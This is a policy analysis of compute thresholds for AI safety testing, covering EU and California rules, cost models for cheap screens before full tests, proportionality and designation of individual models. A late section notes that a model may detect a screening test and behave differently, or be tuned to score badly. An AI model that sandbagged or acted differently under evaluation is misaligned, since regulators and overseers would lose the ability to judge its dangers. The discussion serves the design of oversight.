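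But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance did not want every model tested. It asked the EU to exempt base models from startups and medium-sized companies, and suggested defining the very large ones by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. After the negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP, the alliance welcomed the threshold in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* because it would exclude small firms and probably cover only three American companies at the time. Its position therefore supports testing large developers' models and exempting small developers, as defenders of the compute threshold also want.

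A universal testing duty could even take away the benefit to small firms. If the law treated every fine-tuned model as new, a startup would have to pay for its own tests after the original developer had tested the base model. The EU avoids most of this duplication with its one-third rule for modified models.

The compute threshold can also exempt large companies, because many popular base models fall below it. When a startup fine-tunes one of Alibaba's smaller models, the exemption saves Alibaba the cost of testing it, and the startup builds on a model that nobody had to test.

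In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study what happens when the law puts safety duties on different companies involved in making an AI product. A general developer builds a model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the model and can make it safer, and the two companies share the revenue. In this game, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

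A small example based on the simplest version of their model shows why. Suppose that without regulation the general developer adds one unit of safety and the specialist adds another, for a total of two. The government then requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6 units. If the general developer adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 1.6 to comply. The general developer earns a little less revenue because the product is less safe, but saves more than that on safety work. If the two split revenue as before, the general developer's profit rises by about 7% and the specialist's falls by almost 80%.

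Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can prevent this and leave both better off than with no regulation. The model supports the alliance's claim that leaving large developers alone can hurt small ones. It doesn't settle whether small firms should have to test as well, because it treats safety as something companies can buy in any amount and leaves out the fixed cost of an evaluation.

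### Staying just below the threshold

The exemption also affects competition, since a developer whose model goes slightly over the threshold has to pay for testing. Economists have studied a similar threshold in France, where many labor laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. For instance, these firms have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and give the government detailed information about their staff.

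Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms with just under 50 employees in French data from 1995 to 2007, and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. Some of these firms were productive enough to grow but stayed small to avoid the extra duties that begin at 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues estimate that these duties cost firms above the threshold as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

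Even a low cost can keep a firm from growing. In one example, firms with more than 49 workers pay a 1% tax on wages and a fixed cost equal to 7% of one worker's wage. No firm chooses to have between 50 and 59 workers. A firm that would otherwise have 55 stops at 49 to avoid these costs, because it loses very little by staying smaller.

The same reasoning applies to training compute. Suppose that a model's value rises with the square root of its training compute, as output rises with the number of workers in the French example, and that compute is the only other cost. A developer will then stay at the threshold if

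(√(C/T) − 1)² < F/K

where C is the compute it would otherwise have used, T is the threshold, K is the cost of a training run at the threshold, and F is the cost of complying. At the EU's threshold, The Future Society's compliance estimate is roughly a tenth to a third of the cost of the final run. Developers who would otherwise have used up to 1.7 to 2.5 times the threshold would therefore stay below it. If the final run is only a tenth of the whole project, and the other costs also grow with the size of the model, the range shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.4 times.

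These rough numbers suggest that a testing duty would discourage only developers already close to the threshold. A developer whose training runs grew 2.7-fold a year, the recent pace at the frontier, would pass through even the wider range in less than a year. DeepSeek may have kept V4-Pro just short of the EU's threshold on purpose, but one model is not enough evidence to rule out coincidence.

Another difference is that most of the French costs grew with each additional worker, so they made large firms smaller too. The cost of testing is mostly fixed, and Garicano and colleagues show that a fixed cost doesn't reduce the size of firms well above the threshold. In France, small firms gained from the rules while workers and large firms lost, partly because the rules pushed down wages. An exemption from testing should also help the developers who receive it, but these include large companies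 such as Alibaba when they train small models.

### Ball's argument about incentives

Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks compute is a particularly bad basis for this kind of threshold. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), he compares it with the Dodd-Frank Act, which imposes stricter rules on American banks once they reach a certain size. That creates problems too, but banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross the threshold anyway. Compute is a cost that AI developers already want to reduce, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

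Ball is right that a threshold encourages developers to save compute, but the strength of that incentive depends on the size of the run. At current prices, a method that saves 10% of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run is worth between $3.5 million and $10 million, several times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying. Developers at that scale would look for such methods even without a threshold. The extra incentive is stronger near 10^25 FLOP, where avoiding about €1 million in compliance costs is worth as much as saving 10% to 30% of the compute.

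Using less compute also isn't necessarily evasion, because without better methods it produces a weaker model, which is less likely to need testing. The incentive to stay under the threshold is more worrying when a developer can replace compute that counts toward it with compute that doesn't, for example by distilling a larger model or letting the model reason for longer after training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* similarly argues that the AI Act as a whole gives companies a reason to get around its requirements while obeying its exact wording, because compliance is expensive and the fines are heavy.

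Ball also argues that a threshold fails whether or not regulators adjust it. If they keep raising it to match the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he says already take safety seriously and test their models. If they leave it where it is, it eventually covers much of the industry. But he gives the large companies too much credit. Most firms in the review that CSET cites reported no substantive testing for severe dangers, so a rule that applied only to the largest companies could still change a lot.

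### The cost of crossing the line

For a growing startup, the main problem is how suddenly the duties begin. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section would cross the EU's threshold if it were trained on 9 trillion more tokens. The extra computing would cost between $1.3 million and $3.8 million. Compliance would add about €1 million, or between a quarter and three quarters of the price of the extra training. It would also require several weeks of testing. A large company with a model already above the threshold could make the same improvement without taking on new duties.

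Revenue thresholds have a similar jump. a16z's interview mentions a company with few employees whose annualized revenue reached $500 million after about 15 months, which would put it in the same class as Google and Meta under California's law. This weakens the case for revenue thresholds, which a16z prefers. But a company with that much revenue can at least pay for testing, while a startup that has just passed 10^25 FLOP may have no revenue.

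Duties jump at the compute threshold because almost all of the law's requirements apply only above it. If duties grew with a model's capabilities, the jump would be smaller and developers would have less reason to keep training compute just below the threshold.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI regulation often say that the leading companies want safety rules because the rules would hamper smaller rivals. Political scientists use "regulatory capture" to mean something slightly different, an industry gaining control over its regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new long-distance carrier in 40 years.

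People with very different politics make this charge. Sacks has made it against Anthropic for more than a year. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned in September 2026 that the rules those two companies favored could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* His criticism is more credible than a competitor's because he is an investor in Anthropic and would probably profit if it had fewer rivals.

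Anthropic has supported exempting small developers, both in its June framework and in California's law. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that large companies want testing rules in order to burden small rivals, because a company with that aim would oppose the exemptions.

The leading companies also disagree about which rules they want. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading models every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI preferred yearly audits like those in Illinois, and said that more frequent reviews would delay models that help people defend against cyberattacks. *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), from the Chinese news site CFi.CN,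 says the rule would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If so, it would cost Anthropic money but exempt smaller startups.

Massachusetts may not pass the rule. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version of the bill does not include it, and that the two chambers have until January 5 to agree. Anthropic could still have a selfish reason to support the rule. If the company already works with outside evaluators, complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing, though that rival would also be a large company.

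Some provisions of Anthropic's draft federal bill fit a self-interested motive, but they would protect the company from regulators more than from competitors, and would protect its large rivals just as much. Hashim criticizes the bill for making it hard to block a dangerous model. To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the independent evaluators. The department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI.

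Companies may also ask for rules because they want to know what the government will require of them. In June 2026, after the Trump administration had placed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, executives at leading AI companies told Politico that this improvised oversight was worse than anything Biden had proposed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of those now asking for a formal framework had supported Trump's deregulation.

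None of these proposals would require tests for every model, so the companies' support for them is not evidence that they want every model tested. Their motives also do not reliably predict a rule's effects. Google and Facebook were among the companies that European privacy regulators watched most closely, and France alone has fined Google €250 million over cookies. Yet both companies gained market share from smaller vendors when the GDPR took effect.

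## Lighter duties between full testing and none

A law can drop the compute threshold without requiring tests of every new model. Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about one way to do this in public posts in June 2026. Achiam proposed testing models reasonably expected to contribute to cyberattacks, while Shavit defended compute thresholds as protection for smaller models.

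Achiam's proposal would leave most models alone, so it shows that universal testing is not the only alternative to a threshold. But someone would have to decide what to expect of a model before anyone has tested it, and two lawyers could easily disagree about what is reasonable to expect from a new coding model. A compute limit avoids this problem.

Several other duties also lie between full testing and none. They differ in who pays and in which dangerous models they would miss.

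### A cheap screen before a full test

A short automated test is one way to judge what to expect from a model. In his 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren recommends two tiers of testing. In the first, every general-purpose model takes inexpensive benchmarks of its general ability. It is also tested, for example in simulated chats with users, for signs that it manipulates people or could escape human control. A model that scores below a set minimum and shows no warning signs would generally need no more testing.

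Models that score above the minimum go on to the second tier, which tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, go on to the second tier whatever their scores. A group of experts from several fields would set the minimum, and Vanschoren suggests updating the tests about every six months.

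The developer pays for the screen, but it pays for expensive tests only if its model does well on it or has a sensitive use. Vanschoren doesn't estimate the price or how many models would reach the second tier. A few thousand euros seems plausible for the computing, since one attempt at each of AISI's 78 security tasks would cost at most about $3,100 at the token price used in the section on testing costs.

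The proposal has two weaknesses. Vanschoren himself says that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so the first tier relies on some of the least mature tests available. The exception for sensitive uses also doesn't match the dangers in this debate well. A startup whose model helps doctors read X-rays would have to pay for the second tier, though the model may be useless to anyone planning an attack.

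A screen can also work alongside a compute threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using training compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model trained with enough compute would automatically go into a stricter tier, but one trained with less could still be placed there because of its benchmark scores or its results on dangerous-capability tests. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using compute alone, partly because it doesn't indicate how widely people will use a model. They think it may work best as an easy initial filter.

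### What each dangerous model would cost to find

An example with invented numbers shows how much a screen could save. Suppose developers release 2,000 new models a year, 40 of them above the compute threshold, and a full test costs €1 million. The figure of 40 is fairly realistic for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 38 new models above it in 2027, assuming a steady rate of growth.

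Suppose also that a screen costs €5,000 and flags 2% of the 1,960 models below the threshold, or about 39, for a full test.

| Rule | Screens | Full tests | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models above the threshold | 0 | 40 | €40 million |
| Also screen the rest and test those flagged | 1,960 | about 79 | about €89 million |
| Test every model | 0 | 2,000 | €2,000 million |

Suppose that 0.1% of the models below the threshold are dangerous, which is about two a year, and that the screen flags 80% of them. Adding the screen costs €49 million a year and finds about 1.6 dangerous models, at roughly €31 million each. Testing every model costs an extra €1,960 million a year and finds both, at about €1 billion each. Universal testing therefore costs €1,911 million a year more than the screen and finds one more dangerous model every two and a half years, at nearly €5 billion for each additional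 model.

The number of models affects the total bill but not the cost per dangerous model found, which is

(s + fT) / (pr)

where s is the price of a screen, f is the share of models it flags, T is the price of a full test, p is the share of models that are dangerous, and r is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags. Under universal testing, the cost is T/p. Both formulas assume that a full test never misses a dangerous model.

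The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost with the screen | Cost per dangerous model found, with the screen | Cost per dangerous model found, testing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €89 million | €31 million | €1,000 million |
| Screen flags 20% of models instead of 2% | €442 million | €256 million | €1,000 million |
| Screen finds 20% of dangerous models instead of 80% | €89 million | €125 million | €1,000 million |
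| Screen costs €50,000 instead of €5,000 | €177 million | €88 million | €1,000 million |
| Full test costs €100,000 instead of €1 million | €18 million | €9 million | €100 million |
| 1% of models are dangerous instead of 0.1% | €89 million | €3 million | €100 million |
| 0.01% of models are dangerous | €89 million | €313 million | €10,000 million |

In every row, the screen costs less per dangerous model found. The share of models that are dangerous, which is the hardest number to estimate, doesn't affect this comparison because it changes both costs by the same factor. But the screen has to be much better than chance. If it flagged 2% of models at random, it would find only 2% of the dangerous ones, at €1,250 million each.

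Whether to have a screen at all depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous. Suppose each dangerous model that goes untested has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that does €10 billion of damage, for an average harm of €100 million. If testing prevents that harm, it is worth paying €31 million to find the model, but not €1,000 million. If only 0.01% of models are dangerous, even the screen costs too much. Testing also prevents much less harm when attackers can already download an equally capable model. If they can for half the dangerous models found, the cost of each useful discovery doubles to about €63 million.

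The 2% flag rate looks too low. All eight models in AISLE's first test found the FreeBSD flaw, so a screen based on that task would have flagged all eight. The rate will also rise as small models improve. If 30% of models were flagged and 3% were dangerous, finding each dangerous one would cost only about €13 million, but the yearly cost would be about €640 million.

The cost is also very uneven across developers. Developers below the threshold pay €25,000 on average, but 98% pay €5,000 and the rest, whose models are flagged for a full test, pay about €1 million. Around 38 of the 39 models flagged each year are harmless. A €1 million bill could ruin a startup, so a screen protects small firms much better if someone else pays for the full tests.

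### How much testing EU law can demand

EU law already limits how much testing a regulator can require. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary, and balanced against the burden it creates. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues applied these three conditions to AI testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, though the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) says they wrote in a personal capacity.

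A regulator can learn something useful about a particular risk from a suitable evaluation. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking that the evaluation resembles real conditions, can detect changes in a model's performance, measures abilities relevant to the risk, and follows good scientific practice. A test that every model passes does not meet the second criterion, because it can't distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

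An evaluation is necessary only if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. The burden includes the money and staff needed to create and run the evaluation, and how much it intrudes on the company, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

The regulator then weighs what it would learn from a test against the burden. A riskier model justifies a more burdensome test. If nobody has estimated the risk yet, the regulator can look at early signs such as the training data, how the developer built the model, the expected number of users and whether the weights will be public. The regulator also considers the developer's size and capacity, and how far its constraints are self-imposed. For example, a startup that planned only two days between training and release would have a weak case for skipping a two-week test.

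Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and shows the model which section of code contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws, gives the model less help, and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk. A model that fails even when shown where the flaw is would be unlikely to succeed without that help, but one that succeeds may still be harmless.

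This reasoning would make universal full testing hard to defend in the EU, because if a weak model clearly fails a cheap test, the regulator would learn almost nothing more from a €1 million evaluation. But it doesn't require exempting small models either. Mougan and colleagues point out that EU law also has a precautionary principle, which is a reason to keep testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk.

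The method is still far from a procedure that a small firm could follow. There is no agreed way to compare how informative two evaluations are, or to weigh that information against cost. Mougan and colleagues say the final choice needs a scientifically grounded value judgement, and two regulators could reach different judgements.

### Duties triggered by dangerous data or purposes

A law could instead require a test or review when a developer trains a model on dangerous material or builds it for a dangerous purpose. Hanke and colleagues' proposal for biological models works this way. It would require nothing of most developers and still cover dangerous models below the old 10^23 threshold.

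A testing duty triggered only by hacking data works less well for cyberattacks, because a general-purpose model can learn much of what it needs for them from ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at exploiting real flaws after Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, so the duty would have exempted a very capable hacking model. It would also give developers a reason to remove the data just to avoid the test.

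A model's purpose is an even less reliable guide. A company that trains a model to find security flaws so it can fix them would have to pay for testing, while a better general coding model would be exempt because its developer never mentioned security. Achiam's wording avoids this problem because it concerns what a model is likely to do, whatever its developer intended. But it covers any sufficiently good coding model, so the regulator needs something like a screen to decide which models those are.

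Either trigger has the weakness of relying on developers to report honestly. A regulator can check the size of a training run against a cloud company's records, but those records don't show what was in the data. A developer could leave dangerous data out of its report, so the duty would need to be enforced with random inspections or serious penalties.

### Designating individual models

Another option is to classify models individually, as the European Commission can do when it puts a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with US bills, which often combine high compute thresholds with cost or revenue thresholds. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold under the AI Act, so it could probably introduce something like Vanschoren's first tier without a new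 law.

Under designation, a small developer pays nothing unless the regulator chooses its model, in which case it pays for the full duties. The regulator pays to monitor the market.

This power would also be useful for large developers' models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. A commenter notes that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, though the largest may have used more. Models at or below 10^26 FLOP fall outside California's threshold however capable they are. The EU's lower threshold would cover many of them, and designation could cover the rest.

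The main problem is that the Commission may learn of a model only when the public does, because a developer that expects to stay below the threshold doesn't have to notify it. The Commission can still require tests and safeguards if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but if the weights have been published, designation comes too late to keep the model from attackers. Requiring a short notice before any release of open weights, with the results of a low-cost screening test, would give the Commission a chance to act in time.

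Designation also needs a regulator with the staff to do it. In comments on the draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommended that a law name a capable body to update which models the law covers, require regular reviews, and give that body the information and expertise to do them. Without those resources, the regulator could leave its designation power unused while small models become more dangerous.

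### Relying on the original developer's tests

A law can let a firm that lightly modifies a model rely on the original developer's tests. The EU does this with its one-third rule. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a fixed compute threshold instead. It would have counted a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

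The two rules are almost the same for a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third of which is 3.3 × 10^25. They differ greatly for smaller models. Someone who modifies a model trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek's R1 was, takes on new duties in the EU after adding about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under SB 1047, they could have added more than 20 times as much.

Either rule would save small firms a lot of money. If 100,000 fine-tuned models a year each needed a €5,000 screen, the screens alone would cost €500 million. The original developer would bear the cost instead, and that developer is often larger and knows the model better.

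But added compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. The fine-tuning that produced the reasoning model s1 took only a few millionths of the compute Alibaba used to train the original model. Someone could remove a model's safeguards or teach it about viruses with similarly little compute. The original developer can assess part of this risk by testing a copy it has fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. A law could also withdraw the exemption from anyone who fine-tunes a model on listed dangerous data, however little compute they use.

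Relying on earlier tests also fails when there were none, as when a startup builds on one of Alibaba's exempt models. Developers can exploit this gap too. Ansari cites research on ways to reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding one. If the original model had been screened, the startup would at least know whether that model was weak when released.

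### Public testing and simpler procedures

Governments could pay for the full tests that small developers can't afford. In the example above, testing the 39 flagged models would cost about €39 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would give the US testing institute CAISI $100 million a year. That is about twice the cost of the 39 tests, although CAISI has other work to do.

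Large developers could pay for the screens and extra tests instead. Dividing the €49 million equally among the 40 models above the threshold would add about €1.2 million per model, more than doubling the cost of testing each one. That would be a minor expense for a company that had spent €1 billion on a training run, but a startup just above 10^25 FLOP would notice it and have even more reason to stay below the threshold. Charging in proportion to training compute would mostly avoid this problem.

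Sharing the testing can also lower its total cost, for instance if a public body runs one laboratory trial for several developers' models. Vanschoren recommends shared benchmarking infrastructure and open-source safety tests for the same reason.

Public testing wouldn't increase the number of virologists, however. If one team can test a dozen models a year, testing the 39 flagged models would take three or four teams, and testing all 2,000 would take more than 160. A small developer could still wait months if many flagged models arrived at once. Letting developers release a model if the public body missed a deadline would help, but some dangerous models would then be released untested.

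Another option is to give small firms the same tests with simpler procedures. Documentation and quality management made up 44% of The Future Society's estimated compliance cost at 10^24 FLOP. Halving those costs would save a small firm €180,000, but the regulator would have fewer records to examine if something went wrong.

California's legislators chose to exempt small firms from some duties altogether. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended SB 53, the bill that became the state's current law, to add a $100 million revenue condition and avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the figure to $500 million. An exemption reduces the burden on small firms more than simpler paperwork would, but it could also excuse the developer of another model like R1.

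### Abilities that a screen misses

A cheap screening test may miss what a model can do if the model detects the test and behaves differently, or if it has too few tokens to finish a hard task. A developer can also deliberately tune its model to score badly.

These problems could make the 80% figure in the example far too high. AISI's experiments with larger token limits suggest that a screen with a low limit could clear a model that a more patient attacker could use. Keeping the questions private would make cheating harder, and so would having someone other than the developer run the screen. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the screen later, which should deter developers from submitting a specially weakened version.

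The regulator also needs to know how often the screen misses a dangerous model, and testing a random sample of cleared models wouldn't show this. In the example, the screen clears 1,921 models a year, of which about 0.4 are dangerous. Fully testing 1% of the cleared models would cost €19 million a year and find a dangerous one about once every 250 years.

A better check is to run the same screen on the models above the threshold, which must be fully tested anyway. If full tests show that ten of those 40 models are dangerous and the screen flagged only five of the ten, the screen is unreliable. This would add just €200,000 a year. The results might not carry over perfectly to small models, since a screen that works well on large general-purpose models could still miss a small one with a single dangerous skill.

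A screen written in English is the wrong test for DNA models such as Evo 2. A duty triggered by dangerous training data would suit them better.

Even an imperfect screen is no worse than the exemption it would replace, because a compute threshold alone identifies no dangerous models below it. The main risk is that people trust a cleared model too much. A company might take fewer precautions because its model passed, or a regulator might stop watching for signs of misuse.

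### Vague duties and legal risk

A small firm may suffer more from a vague rule than from an expensive one. A firm that must test any model "reasonably expected" to help with cyberattacks has to guess how a regulator or court will read those words after something has gone wrong. A large company can ask its lawyers, but a startup may pay for tests it doesn't need or give up on releasing the model. Its customers may also prefer a bigger supplier, as websites did when the GDPR took effect.

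California legislators faced this kind of uncertainty with SB 1047. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model expected to be about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators then limited it to models that both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. The new wording was much clearer, but it would have excluded a model like R1, which the old wording might well have covered.

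The EU has had a similar difficulty with the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the criteria are often abstract and leave companies to make part of the assessment themselves. It says the Commission has never set out a specific method for calculating risk.

Experts haven't settled on an alternative to compute. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements and also consulted the public. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, but disagreed about the role of training compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds that combine compute with evaluation results might work better than existing ones.

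A published screen could remove much of the uncertainty. The law could keep a broad duty like Achiam's but presume that a developer has met it if the model passes the screen and the developer has used no listed dangerous data. For about €5,000, a startup would have nearly as much certainty as Shavit's compute limit offers. It would lose the presumption if it had cheated or already knew that the model was dangerous.

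Developers would still face some uncertainty, because they can run the screen only once they have a model. A developer might spend millions on training and then find that it needs a full test. Running the screen on unfinished versions would give some warning.

Changes to the screen would create uncertainty too. If regulators updated it every six months, as Vanschoren suggests, a model could meet the standard when training began and fail it by the time it ended. The law could let developers use the version in force when they started training, but regulators would then clear some models with an outdated test.
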